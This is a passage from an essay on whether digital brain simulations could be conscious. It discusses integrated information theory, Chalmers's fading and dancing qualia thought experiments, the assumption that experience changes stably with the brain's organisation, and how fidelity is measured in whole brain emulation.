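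In 2022 Marcus Arvan and Maley used this idea in an argument about panpsychism, the view that consciousness or its precursors exist in the basic constituents of matter. They pointed out that firing rates and experienced loudness both tend to rise with the intensity of a sound. If the basic constituents of matter have tiny experiences, they argued, the brain must combine them in an analog way into one coherent experience. Digital computation depends on digits rather than on these magnitudes, so it may be unable to produce coherent experience. Someone who rejects panpsychism has little reason to accept this conclusion. The correlation between firing rate and loudness also doesn't show that experiencing loudness requires a rising physical quantity, since something can represent a louder sound without itself increasing, as a word does.

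One could reply to Brinz that a stored number is a higher-level property of many capacitors, much as temperature is of many molecules. Brinz answers that hotter and colder have a natural order, whereas a coding scheme decides which pattern of bits stands for the larger number. Under another scheme, the same pattern could stand for a smaller number.

But the patterns' effects in the machine give them an order that doesn't depend on convention. Suppose the program controls a robot arm, and a stronger simulated field makes the arm move further. An engineer who knew nothing about the code could set the five capacitors to each of their 32 possible patterns, measure how far the arm moved each time, and recover the order from weakest field to strongest. This is enough for the causal comparison that Kanai and Ma want to make, but not for someone who wants one physical quantity that rises with the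 field, because no single capacitor's charge does.

Brinz also objects that a computer simulating a network of neurons lacks the network's physical connections as well as its quantities. The robot arm does not resolve this objection. In the simulation, the capacitors that represent two connected neurons have no more direct contact with each other than those of two unconnected neurons. The processor reads a number from one place, calculates, and writes the result to another.

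### Living matter and physical constitution

Seth's biological naturalism, which ties feelings to the regulation of a living body, leads to a stricter requirement. A program can store a number for blood sugar and raise it whenever it gets too low. If the program fails to do this, the computer keeps running, but a person whose blood sugar falls too far loses consciousness and may die. If experience depends on this connection with survival, even a perfectly accurate number can't substitute for blood sugar itself.

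Machines can regulate their own temperature too, so defenders of this view have to explain which kind of self-maintenance matters. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) proposes a thermodynamic condition, that causal power must belong to a material that sustains it against the dissipation of energy. This condition also needs refining, because computers counteract dissipation too. The capacitors in ordinary memory chips leak, and the computer has to recharge them many times a second. A defender could reply that the stored pattern doesn't obtain the energy for this, whereas a living cell helps obtain its own.

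In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) also holds that a stored number is not enough, but for a more general reason. He argues that symbolic computation is only a description, and that it exists because an agent with experiences has sorted continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. Bishop and Nasuto report that he applies this argument to robots, whose sensors turn light or pressure into continuous voltages. A converter turns the voltages into digits, the program works on the digits, and motors turn the results back into physical force. The program never deals with light or pressure, so in Lerchner's view having a body does not help a robot have experiences.

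The retina turns light into electrical and chemical signals, and the visual cortex receives spikes, so conversion alone can't be the problem. Lerchner's argument therefore depends on the claim that digits mean nothing without an interpreter. Kanai and Ma can accept this claim and still point out that changing a bit changes what the machine does. Lerchner does not think consciousness requires biology, but he holds that a conscious artificial system would owe its consciousness to its specific physical constitution. This leaves open which constitution is the right one.

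### Integrated information theory and stored-program computers

Integrated information theory also implies that most simulated minds are not conscious, but for a reason that has little to do with physical quantities or continuity. The theory identifies an experience with a system's cause-effect structure, meaning how each part, and each combination of parts, constrains the system's possible past and future states. Researchers measure integration by cutting the system where a cut changes this structure least. If that cut leaves the structure the same, the integrated information is zero, and the system as a whole has no experience. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, conclude that digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even while faithfully simulating a human brain.

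*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a simple system of on-off units with a basic stored-program computer that simulates it perfectly. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) gives the details. The simple system, PQRS, has four logic gates, and the computer has 117. PQRS forms a single integrated whole. The computer as a whole has zero integrated information, and it breaks up into small groups of gates with trivial structures of their own. These structures are unrelated to PQRS and would be the same if the computer simulated a different system.

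The gates in both systems are either on or off, so the simulation involves no rounding error. It fails because of how the computer's gates are connected. This sets the theory apart from Seth's and Maley's views, because PQRS is itself an electronic circuit with no continuous variables in its description. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a silicon brain could be conscious as we are if its causal structure were similar enough to a natural brain's.

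*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes an even closer match that is still not enough. Three systems, each with three on-off units, give the same outputs and pass through the same pattern of eight numbered states. But each number corresponds to a different combination of on and off units in each system, so the units affect each other differently and, according to the theory, the systems differ in experience. Kanai and Ma's definition could also distinguish them if it counted interventions on single units.

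A metric can compare the right physical quantity and still miss what matters in the theory. Tononi and Koch hold that a neuron that happens to be silent still contributes to an experience, because it could have fired and its silence makes some past and future states less likely. If a drug prevents the same neuron from firing, it stops contributing. Its activity is zero in both cases, whether one compares numbers or real voltages, so only a metric that includes interventions can distinguish them.

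The result for 117 gates may not extend to a large computer. In the 2014 preprint of *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch only suspected that a computer simulating a brain would break up into many small systems, because each component of a digital circuit receives signals from and sends signals to few others. *Life as Plasmas* goes further and puts the integrated information of an exact brain simulation on digital hardware at about zero. Findlay and colleagues prove that, according to the theory, two systems can have the same function without having the same experience, but nobody has calculated the integrated information of a real computer running a brain simulation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions that David Chalmers publicly asked for an explanation of why the theory rules out consciousness in computers of the standard design. Even a complete explanation would only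 show what the theory implies, and the theory is in dispute.

### Choosing the units

Kanai and Ma reply by questioning which units the calculation starts from. Some defenders of integrated information theory classify a machine as a stored-program computer and then use its hardware components as the units. Kanai and Ma say this choice is made from outside the system, because combinations of hardware variables might capture the system's own organisation better.

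A small example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that two voltages, *a* and *b*, change at each step according to these rules:

new *a* = 0.7*a* + 0.2*b*
new *b* = 0.2*a* + 0.7*b*

The voltages *a* and *b* affect each other, so separating them would change what happens next. But we can also describe the same circuit by their sum, *a* + *b*, and their difference, *a* − *b*, which don't affect each other. At each step, the sum shrinks to 0.9 of its value and the difference to 0.5. Whether the circuit is connected or consists of two independent parts therefore depends on which variables we use as units.

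This supports Kanai and Ma's point that a verdict about integration depends on the units, but it creates a problem for them. Take two circuits with no connection between them, one in which *a* shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step and one in which *b* shrinks to 0.5. Their sum and difference affect each other, since the new sum is 0.7 times the old sum plus 0.2 times the old difference. If any combination could be a unit, two circuits on different continents might count as one integrated system. Kanai and Ma leave open which units are the right ones, so they still need a rule that allows the combinations corresponding to simulated neurons and excludes this sum and difference.

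Integrated information theory already allows small parts to be grouped into larger units. Tononi and Koch treat a neuron as a large unit made of molecules, and say it is the relevant unit only if causal power is greatest at that level. One could in principle look for groups of transistors and moments that correspond to simulated neurons and calculate their integrated information. Under the exclusion postulate, which Kanai and Ma don't assume, even a high value would not be enough if an overlapping system at another level had a higher one.

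### What does the physical quantity do?

Apart from the dispute about units, the main argument for accepting a number is that the critic has to explain what the physical quantity does that the number can't. The field in the brain shifts the timing of spikes, and the number that represents it in the program shifts the timing of simulated spikes. If the number affects the rest of the simulation in every way that the field affects the rest of the brain, the critic seems unable to name anything the field does that the number doesn't.

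Critics often answer by pointing to other simulations. Tononi and Koch point out that a simulated star doesn't bend the space around the computer. But a simulated pocket calculator really does add, so the star example supports the critics only if consciousness is more like gravity than like addition. Kanai and Ma similarly note that simulated water doesn't wet the computer but can function as water inside the simulation, for instance by making a virtual body float.

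A number alone is not enough when a simulated part has to affect something outside the simulation. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip and leaves its neighbours alone. If the neighbours respond to electric fields, the chip has to produce a real field, because a number in its memory would not affect them. If they respond to dopamine, the chip may have to release real dopamine. This supports an objection by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, which Brinz cites, that a perfect replacement for a neuron would have to be closer to a duplicate than to the electronic chips in Chalmers's thought experiments. But if a program simulates all the neurons and the fluid around them, nothing outside the program has to respond to the field, so the number only needs to affect other numbers in the program.

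The critic can also refuse to name a further role. A list of simulated molecular speeds lacks the heat of water because that heat consists in the motion of the molecules, not because the motion has some further role. Someone who holds that experience consists in a field can answer in the same way. Insisting that only a causal role could make the field relevant assumes functionalism. But the critic still needs a reason to choose the field over the many other quantities in a brain. If the field has no effect that the number lacks, this reason has to come from a theory rather than a measurement.

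Another proposal is that the simulation contains a virtual field, which someone could measure with virtual instruments. Brinz rejects this as a way of duplicating the brain, since even Chalmers, who believes that virtual objects are real, accepts that virtual properties are not the physical properties they resemble. Brinz also cites Claus Beisbart's argument that a computation doesn't determine what its virtual objects are, because the same program could represent trees catching fire or people catching a disease. This is a good objection to calling the number a field, but it is less of a problem for functionalists, who don't claim that it is one. On their view, if a program describes two systems with exactly the same causal organisation equally well, it only needs to share that organisation with either of them.

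### Analog and neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic hardware is electronics modelled on the nervous system, with many artificial neurons connected by artificial synapses. It lies between an ordinary computer and a brain. Some neuromorphic chips are digital and store numbers as bits, while others use continuous voltages or currents. In 1991 Mahowald and Douglas built an analog circuit that responded to an injected current with spikes much like those of a cortical neuron, though on a scale of about 1 V instead of 100 mV. Newer chips can represent the strengths of synapses with memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them.

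An analog chip could represent the field in the earlier example by the voltage on a capacitor, which would rise from 1.5 to 1.6 V as the brain's field rose from 1.5 to 1.6 mV per millimetre. This voltage meets the demand for a quantity that varies with what it represents, but it is harder to say whether it is also the same quantity. If the capacitor's plates are 10 nanometres apart, the real electric field between them rises in the right proportion. However, it is a hundred million times stronger than the brain's field and occupies a tiny gap instead of surrounding thousands of neurons. Someone who requires a real field therefore has to say whether its strength, its shape or only its relative changes matter.

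The table compares three kinds of machine with the demands discussed above.

| Demand | Ordinary digital computer | Digital neuromorphic chip | Analog chip with memristors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterpart with the right causal role for each variable (Kanai and Ma) | Possible, but disputed | Possible, but disputed | Possible |
| A physical quantity that rises and falls with each variable (Maley, Brinz on computation) | No | No, where it stores the variables as bits | Yes, for simple neural networks |
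| A cause-effect structure like the brain's (integrated information theory) | No, according to the theory's defenders | Depends on the wiring | Depends on the wiring |
| The brain's own quantities and processes (Brinz on biology) | No | No | Some voltages and currents, but usually not ions or dopamine |
| A living body that maintains itself (a strict reading of Seth) | No | No | No |

Brinz notes that real memristors only approximate the ideal component, so an analog chip may follow a brain's voltages less accurately than a 64-bit program does. A metric that compares values would then rank the program higher, but one that requires a physical quantity proportional to those voltages would rank the chip higher.

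Some experimental devices come closer to the brain's chemistry. Brinz describes one that uses differences in ion concentration and another, built by Keene and colleagues in 2020, that connects an organic electronic component to living cells. The cells release dopamine, which changes the strength of the artificial synapse, whereas a program would represent the dopamine with a number. By Brinz's count, existing devices separately meet each of his criteria for duplicating the brain, except possibly the right connections between the parts. No single device comes close to meeting them all, and he expects researchers to find further criteria.

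## Do small physical differences make only small differences to experience?

A small distance between a brain and a simulation is reassuring only if small differences in organisation make at most small differences to experience. Kanai and Ma assume this without arguing for it. The main arguments for it are two thought experiments in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995), in which chips gradually replace neurons. The chips copy the neurons exactly, so the arguments give less support to a simulation that only approximates a brain. Research on perception and anaesthesia also suggests that consciousness can appear or vanish abruptly. The assumption is therefore easier to defend for a wide-awake brain than for one close to losing consciousness.

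### Three ways for experience to depend on organisation

Mathematicians call the inequality in the stability assumption Lipschitz continuity. It means that a single number, *L*, limits how sensitive experience can be to organisation, whichever two systems we compare. Ordinary continuity requires only that we can make the difference in experience as small as we like by making the difference in organisation small enough.

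Suppose one number, *x*, measures a system's organisation and another measures its experience. The table shows how much experience changes when *x* rises from 0 by different amounts.

| How experience depends on *x* | *x* rises by 0.01 | *x* rises by 0.0001 | *x* rises by 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3*x* (Lipschitz continuous) | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| √*x* (continuous, but not Lipschitz) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
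| 0 when *x* is 0, and 1 when it is higher (a jump) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the square root, the change in experience is 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the change in *x*, so no single *L* is large enough. A researcher could still choose a tolerance, but would have to make the error in organisation a hundred times smaller to make the error in experience ten times smaller. With the jump, no tolerance is small enough for a system at *x* = 0.

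Both failures occur only near *x* = 0. If we consider only systems with an *x* of at least 0.25, the square root satisfies the inequality with an *L* of 1, and the third kind of experience doesn't change at all.

A researcher could also satisfy the assumption by changing the metric. If experience jumps just above *x* = 0, she can add 1 to the distance between any two systems on opposite sides of the jump, and the assumption then holds with *L* = 1. But she has to know where the jump is to calculate the distance, so she can't use the metric to find out whether a simulation is on the right side.

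### What is a distance between experiences?

Kanai and Ma use a distance between experiences only "where such a measure is meaningful". It is most clearly meaningful for experiences that one person can compare, such as colours. A researcher can ask someone to rate how different the colours in each pair look, then place the colours on a map, called a quality space, so that the distances match the ratings as closely as possible. On this map, orange lies between red and yellow, and the hues form a loop because purple resembles both red and blue. The ratings may not meet the conditions for a metric, since people sometimes rate the same pair differently depending on which colour comes first.

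Another approach is to count just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. Two experiences can still be more than zero distance apart when the person can't distinguish them, even on a pseudometric. Chalmers points out that nine shades might lie between a dark red and a slightly darker one, with no noticeable difference between neighbours. If each of the ten steps had a length of zero, the distance from the first shade to the last would also be zero, although the person can tell those two apart. The researcher would therefore have to give each unnoticeable step a small length.

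*Consciousness & Continuity* gives examples of smooth experiences, such as hearing a gradually rising pitch or feeling a room slowly warm up. These examples make it natural to represent experiences as points in a continuous space, but they do not show that experience depends smoothly on the brain, because a tiny change in the brain might still move someone from one end of the space to the other.

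None of these methods covers the difference between having an experience and having none. Nobody can rate how similar red looks to the absence of any experience, because there is nothing to compare red with. Seeing black doesn't count as an absence, since a person in a dark room still has a visual experience. Seeing a paler color isn't closer to having no experience, either. Schwitzgebel (2024) notes in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* that it is natural to think of seeing pink as a different experience from seeing red, not as less of an experience.

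A researcher therefore has to decide how far "no experience" is from every experience, and that choice can determine whether stability holds. Suppose she puts every experience, however faint, at least 1 away from no experience. If a brain loses consciousness through 1,000 changes in organisation of 0.001 each, one of them must take it from some experience to none, so *L* must be at least 1,000. If the same process can be divided into ever smaller changes, no *L* is large enough.

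She could instead let the distance from "no experience" shrink towards zero as an experience gets fainter. *L* can then be finite, but only if experience can fade gradually to nothing. *Borderline consciousness* defends the related view that sometimes experience is neither definitely present nor definitely absent. Nick Bostrom has suggested that the amount of experience can vary while its quality stays the same, much as there is more pain when more people are in pain. Each view needs a different scale, and similarity judgements can't decide between them.

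### Fading qualia

Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Chalmers uses his first thought experiment to argue that a system with the same organisation as a conscious person would be conscious too:

1. Suppose that a robot could have the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience, because it is made of silicon.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into such a robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. The organisation would stay the same throughout.
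3. At some stage, experience would either vanish suddenly or fade away.
4. Sudden loss is implausible, because replacing one neuron would then switch off a rich experience. The laws of nature would contain a discontinuity unlike any we know of.
5. Fading is implausible too. Halfway through, a person whom Chalmers calls Joe might see pale pink where he used to see bright red. He would still say and believe that he saw bright red, although he is rational and his brain functions as it always did.
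6. The supposition in the first step is therefore probably false.

The organisation never changes, so a metric that compares only organisation gives a distance of zero between any two stages. The argument therefore supports the stability assumption only when the distance multiplied by *L* is zero. The fourth step applies more widely, because if nature contains no such discontinuities, slightly different organisations can't produce abruptly different experiences either. But this would establish only ordinary continuity. Even if each process has an *L* of 3, a chain of ten could multiply a difference by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

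The fifth step relies on Joe's beliefs about his own experience. Schwitzgebel objects that the people Chalmers wants to persuade don't yet trust the robot's claim to be conscious, so they have no reason to trust someone who is almost entirely robot. It is also unclear where along the series they should begin to trust the reports. Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe could be wrong. If the part of his brain that forms beliefs about experience gets the same signals from the chips that it used to get from neurons, it will form the same beliefs whether or not the experience is there.

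In reply to a similar objection, Chalmers says that people who are badly mistaken about their experience, such as blind patients who insist that they can see, have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe does not. But Mogensen reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) that Ned Block thinks Joe does have an impairment, because his introspection is misfiring. It would beg the question to say that nothing can be wrong with Joe just because his organisation is normal.

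Mogensen himself objects that experience need neither vanish suddenly nor fade. Suppose that a vivid experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it gradually becomes unclear whether the thing that has it still counts as a brain. Similarly, if people replace a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold bit by bit, there is no exact moment when it stops being a bronze statue, and it never becomes a statue of someone else. On this view, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other, such as a paler one. The distance between his experience and the original then has no definite value, so it is indeterminate whether the stability inequality holds.

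Mogensen also defends sudden loss. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks in ever fainter pencil, the socks stay bright yellow until no sentence is left on the page. What an experience represents might likewise stay vivid while the brain activity that carries it deteriorates, then disappear when that activity does. If this is right, stability fails at the point of disappearance, and Joe is not mistaken about how bright the colours look before then.

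This defence depends on an assumption that many researchers would reject. If surgeons replaced only the neurons for vision, one would expect Joe to lose his sight without noticing and keep his hearing. To avoid this result, Mogensen assumes that the activity for vision or hearing is conscious only as part of the whole pattern, so Joe can't definitely lose one and keep the other.

### Dancing qualia

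The second thought experiment concerns systems with the same organisation but different experiences. Suppose a person sees red and a silicon copy of her sees blue. A series of systems connects them, with chips replacing 10%, 20%, 30% of the neurons, and so on. Since red can't turn into blue in ten unnoticeable steps, two neighbours in this series must have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines giving one of them a second circuit, built like the corresponding circuit in the other, and a switch between the two circuits.

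Each time someone flips the switch, her experience should change from one colour to the other. But both circuits affect the rest of her brain in the same way, so she notices nothing, even if she is paying full attention. Chalmers finds this extremely implausible. He adds that the molecules in an ordinary neuron change constantly while its function stays the same. If such details affected experience, our own qualia might be changing all the time without our noticing.

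Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that it would not be absurd for introspection to miss the change if the front of the brain received exactly the same signals. In the later post, he compares this to a device that converts the light from a red tree so that the tree looks green, even to someone with excellent eyesight. He also thinks we may often miss small changes, such as a slight change in a shade of maroon during a blink, because our memory for colour isn't precise enough.

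Chalmers originally thought this was the stronger of his two arguments, though Mogensen reports that he now prefers the one about fading. Even if this argument succeeds, it leaves room for small differences. Chalmers accepts that it can't rule out a change from dark red to a slightly darker red that the person wouldn't have noticed anyway.

### What if the chips are only approximate?

Chalmers's principle applies only to systems with exactly the same organisation. A chip that rounds voltages does not copy every voltage-dependent response of a neuron, so the principle may not apply to a digital simulation of a brain. The chip and the neuron may still share an organisation at a coarser grain, for example if both produce the same spikes in response to every input. His arguments then apply unchanged, provided that experience depends on organisation at that grain.

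If the chips alter the organisation, the argument against fading is weaker. Chalmers accepts that experience fades when someone falls asleep, because the person's abilities and judgements change too. Faulty chips might have a similar effect. After a million replacements, the person's experience might have faded, but he might also respond more slowly, confuse similar colours and correctly report that everything looked dull.

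Small errors can also add up over many replacements. If each chip changes the brain's organisation by 0.000001, a million chips could change it by as much as 1. With an *L* of 3, stability would limit the change in experience to 0.000003 per replacement, but only to 3 in total. So even if a researcher observes that each replacement makes no noticeable difference, this doesn't show that the finished simulation is close to the original brain.

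The argument against dancing qualia adapts better. Suppose that flipping the switch changes some spike times by a tenth of a millisecond and that this has no effect on what the person notices, remembers or does. If an attentive person can always notice a large change in experience, any change in this person's experience must have been small. This conclusion is close to what the stability assumption requires, but the argument depends on the same trust in introspection that Schwitzgebel rejects.

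Ordinary brain activity also provides some evidence that small physical differences make only small differences to experience. Membrane voltages fluctuate by millivolts without any obvious effect on experience, so replacing one random fluctuation with another of the same size is unlikely to matter much. This evidence doesn't cover an error that shifts every voltage in the same direction, or a brain so close to losing consciousness that a fluctuation could be enough to cause the loss.

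### All-or-none perception

People watching a rapid series of images for two targets often miss the second if it appears roughly 200 to 500 ms after the first. Psychologists call this the attentional blink. In one experiment, participants rated the visibility of a target word on a continuous scale, but they used the scale in an all-or-none way. During the blink, they either identified a word as well as they did at other times or did not detect it at all.

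The researchers suggested that neural activity either dies out or amplifies itself to a much higher level. Workspace theorists call this amplification ignition. A slight difference in activity just after the word appears could determine which happens, and random fluctuations would explain why the same word is visible on one trial and invisible on the next.

All-or-none ratings do not prove that experience is all or none. Participants may see a faint word and still report seeing nothing because they aren't confident enough to give a middle rating. People use the middle of the scale in some other tasks, so the result may also depend on what they are looking at and what they have to do.

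### Losing and regaining consciousness

A patient given a slowly increasing dose of anaesthetic may stop responding over a narrow range of doses. But if 100 patients each stop responding abruptly at slightly different doses, the share who still respond falls smoothly from 100% to 0%. The smooth curve therefore doesn't show that each patient loses consciousness gradually.

Patients also tend to lose responsiveness at a higher anaesthetic concentration than the one at which they regain it. This is called hysteresis, and it occurs partly because the concentration in the brain lags behind the concentration in the blood. But experiments on mice and fruit flies have found hysteresis that this lag doesn't fully explain, which researchers call neural inertia. It implies that a brain may be either awake or anaesthetised at the same concentration, depending on its previous state. A metric that compared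 only drug concentrations would put those two states at distance zero.

Responsiveness is an imperfect guide to consciousness, since some patients who seemed unconscious later report dreams. Thresholds in this field also do not always indicate an abrupt change. For example, the 42% threshold for glucose use after brain injury divides groups of patients, but it does not show that anyone's experience suddenly disappears at that level.

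### A steep change is not a jump

Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, use a mathematical model to show how smooth laws can lead to an abrupt loss of experience. As Mogensen describes it, the vividness of experience, *H*, changes at the rate

*rH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵,

where *r* corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values. The important question is where *H* settles:

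| Value of *r* | Where *H* can settle |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Only at a vivid level, above 1 |
| Between −0.25 and 0 | At 0, or at a vivid level between 0.71 and 1 |
| Below −0.25 | Only at 0 |

If *r* falls slowly from above 0, vividness declines to about 0.71 and then drops suddenly to 0 when *r* falls below −0.25. If *r* then rises, *H* stays at 0 until *r* reaches 0. The model therefore has hysteresis, like the brain under anaesthesia.

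Mogensen objects that there is no positive reason to think vividness follows this equation. He also points out that *H* passes through every intermediate value as it falls from 0.71 to 0, and that the equation alone does not determine whether this happens quickly. The closer *r* is to −0.25 when the collapse begins, the longer it takes. So the model is compatible with Chalmers's claim that the laws of nature contain no brute discontinuities.

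Whether it is compatible with stability depends on the metric. Two brains with *r* at −0.249 and −0.251 may both start with vivid experiences, but *H* will settle at about 0.73 in the first and 0 in the second. If the metric compares only *r*, the brains are 0.002 apart, so *L* would have to be at least 365, and pairs closer to the threshold would require a larger *L*. If *H* is also the strength of some brain-wide activity and the metric includes it, the activity differs by 0.73 by the time the experiences do, so an *L* of 1 is enough.

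The same applies to the attentional blink. Two trials may be almost identical shortly after the word appears and very different a few hundred milliseconds later. If the person sees the word only once the activity has spread, the large difference in experience comes with a large difference in the brain. Stability rules out a large difference in experience between brains that are similar at the time, but experience can still change rapidly when the brain does.

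Experiments can't establish a true jump, because any measurements with gaps between them also fit a very steep slope. If experience rises from 0 to 1 as organisation changes by 0.002, we can infer only that *L* is at least 500. The distinction may matter little in practice to a researcher choosing a tolerance, because even with an *L* of 500, she would need to keep the organisation within 0.0001 to guarantee an error in experience below 0.05.

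### When a different system wins

Under integrated information theory, a tiny physical difference can make a discontinuous difference to experience. According to the theory's exclusion postulate, if several overlapping systems have integrated information, only the one with the most is conscious. For example, a large network in a brain might have integrated information of 5 + *x* and a smaller network inside it 5 − *x*, where *x* depends on the strength of one connection. If *x* changed from 0.001 to −0.001, the smaller network would be conscious instead of the large one.

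The highest value is 5.001 in both cases, but the cause-effect structure that the theory identifies with experience switches from one network's to the other's. If the larger network includes areas for hearing and the smaller one does not, a tiny change in one connection could remove sound from the experience. Similarly, a single vote can change who wins an election while hardly changing the winner's share.

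A defender of the theory could accept this. A general rule determines where the switch happens, so the switch is less arbitrary than experience vanishing when exactly half of the neurons are silicon. She could also argue that close contests are rare in healthy, awake brains, though nobody has calculated the values needed to show this. But if one did occur, only perfect accuracy could guarantee that a simulation had the same winner.

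Kanai and Ma avoid this kind of jump because they don't adopt the exclusion postulate. If overlapping systems can be conscious at the same time, a small change in *x* need not remove either experience. Whether stability holds therefore depends partly on the theory of consciousness, so a researcher who assumes stability is not neutral between theories.

### A tolerance for a region

Kanai and Ma state their assumption for a class of systems rather than for all systems at once. A researcher can therefore claim stability within a region of similar brain states without claiming it at the borders, where consciousness might appear or vanish. Her tolerance for differences between the simulation and the brain must then be smaller than the brain's distance from the nearest border. Otherwise, a simulation could be within the tolerance but across the border.

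For example, suppose that *L* is 3 within the region of alert wakefulness and that an alert brain is 0.05 from its border. A simulation within 0.02 of this brain must be in the same region, so its experience differs by less than 0.06. If the person becomes drowsy and her brain is only 0.01 from the border, the same accuracy no longer guarantees a similar experience, because the simulation might already be asleep.

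Crossing a border at a slightly different time may be harmless, unlike never crossing it. If a simulation wakes up ten seconds late, it differs greatly from the brain for those ten seconds but may match it closely for the rest of the day. Under a metric that reports only the largest difference at any moment, this would count as a serious failure, as a late spike does.

The region also has to include the simulation. Research on perception, sleep and anaesthesia concerns living brains, so at best it supports stability among them. If experience requires a physical property that digital computers lack, a tolerance based on comparisons between brains would not apply to comparisons between a brain and a digital simulation.

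## How should a metric be built when the relevant variables are unknown?

A researcher judging a simulation can't wait for agreement on which variables matter to consciousness. People who build brain simulations already choose variables and tests, but usually to predict behaviour or neural activity, not to judge whether a simulation has experiences. Their practice is a useful starting point, but their tests omit many candidate variables. Adding the scores for different variables into one total relies on an unstated guess about which variables matter. It is safer to keep the scores separate and state the verdict that follows from each theory of consciousness.

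### Levels of emulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reserve the word "emulation" for a program that copies a brain's internal causal dynamics, at some suitable level of detail, as well as its outward behaviour. The program must have all the brain's relevant properties, and they consider it crucial to determine which properties are relevant. They compare brain emulation to running an old computer's software on a new computer through an emulator. The emulator usually copies what the old machine did with its bits and ignores the electronics, but it might have to simulate the electronics too if an effect depended on an analog video circuit.

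They sort brain models into eleven levels, adapted from a list by John Fiala:

| Level | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | High-level information processing, or brain regions and their connections |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spikes, the firing properties of neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents, ion channels, ion concentrations and states of modulation |
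| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism |
| 7–9 | Also proteins and gene expression, then the structure of protein complexes, then their places in the cell |
| 10–11 | Also the positions of single molecules, then quantum interactions |

None of these descriptions includes the electric field between cells. A level-5 model contains the currents that produce this field, so a programmer could calculate it, but she would do so only if she thought it was worth including.

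Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants at their 2007 workshop on which level an emulation would need. Most answers fell between levels 4 and 6. Two people thought a coarser model might do, and two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. The poll is weak evidence about experience, because the workshop deliberately avoided the philosophy of mind. The roadmap's success criteria do include a "mind emulation", which would have the same kind of subjective states as the original brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom set it aside as too hard to put into practice.

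Sandberg and Bostrom expect some level of detail to be enough because of scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following each atom, because the two processes happen on very different scales. In a turbulent fluid the scales are not separate, and nobody can predict the large eddies without simulating the small ones. If the brain resembles the laser, a simulation can replace everything below some level with a summary of its effects. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances sometimes have large consequences. They also accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no suitable separation of scales. Even a clean separation would show only that the smaller variables make no functional difference to the larger ones.

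The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, later criticised the roadmap in an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014). He objected that the roadmap dealt almost exclusively with scanning the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. For example, a scan might show two synapses of the same size without showing that one has twice the effect of the other. Koene considers system identification fundamental to any question about levels of detail.

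### Fidelity as a profile of test results

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose choosing an emulation's level of detail by testing the resulting emulation. They define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the person whose brain supplied the data. Some of their tests compare network activity, including firing rates, intervals between spikes, synchrony and responses to stimuli. Others compare memory, language, movement, planning and social skills. The goal is to match the person rather than to score high, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

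Such tests can settle some technical choices. If a program's time step is too long, its neurons may fire together when they shouldn't. This false synchrony fades as the step gets shorter, so a researcher who measures it can keep shortening the step until it disappears. Tests are less helpful for choosing between different kinds of improvement. Linssen and Koene point out that nobody knows in advance whether adding bits to each number or doubling the number of compartments in each neuron would help more for the same amount of computation.

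They consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient for fidelity. There is no standard set, and many of the tests have no established passing score. They also assume that whole brain emulation is feasible, and note that people disagree about which capacities would give an emulation moral status.

Consciousness poses a further difficulty because all of these tests record neural activity or what a person does and says. A variable such as metabolism affects the results only through its influence on these. Linssen and Koene mention cell metabolism and the local control of blood flow as processes whose effects on behaviour may be very hard to detect without specific tests. A designer trying to save money would be tempted to leave them out, but someone who thinks experience depends on metabolism would then consider the emulation a failure.

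### What the makers of recent simulations compared

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes BAAIWorm, Zhao and colleagues' 2024 simulation of *C. elegans*, a worm with some 300 neurons. The simulation has 136 neurons, divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel and a body with 96 muscles. Its makers checked the electrical properties of five neurons against recordings from real ones, compared the network's activity with calcium imaging of living worms, and showed that the simulated worm could find its way to a chemical in a realistic zigzag.

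The reported mean squared error between the network's two tables of correlations was 0.076. Each correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the activity of two neurons rises and falls together. A typical correlation was therefore wrong by about √0.076, or 0.28. This distance is a pseudometric because it can be zero between different recordings. The correlations would be the same if every neuron's activity varied twice as much, or if the whole recording ran backwards. The network's makers chose the properties of its synapses to reproduce observed activity, so the score also reflects how well this fitting worked.

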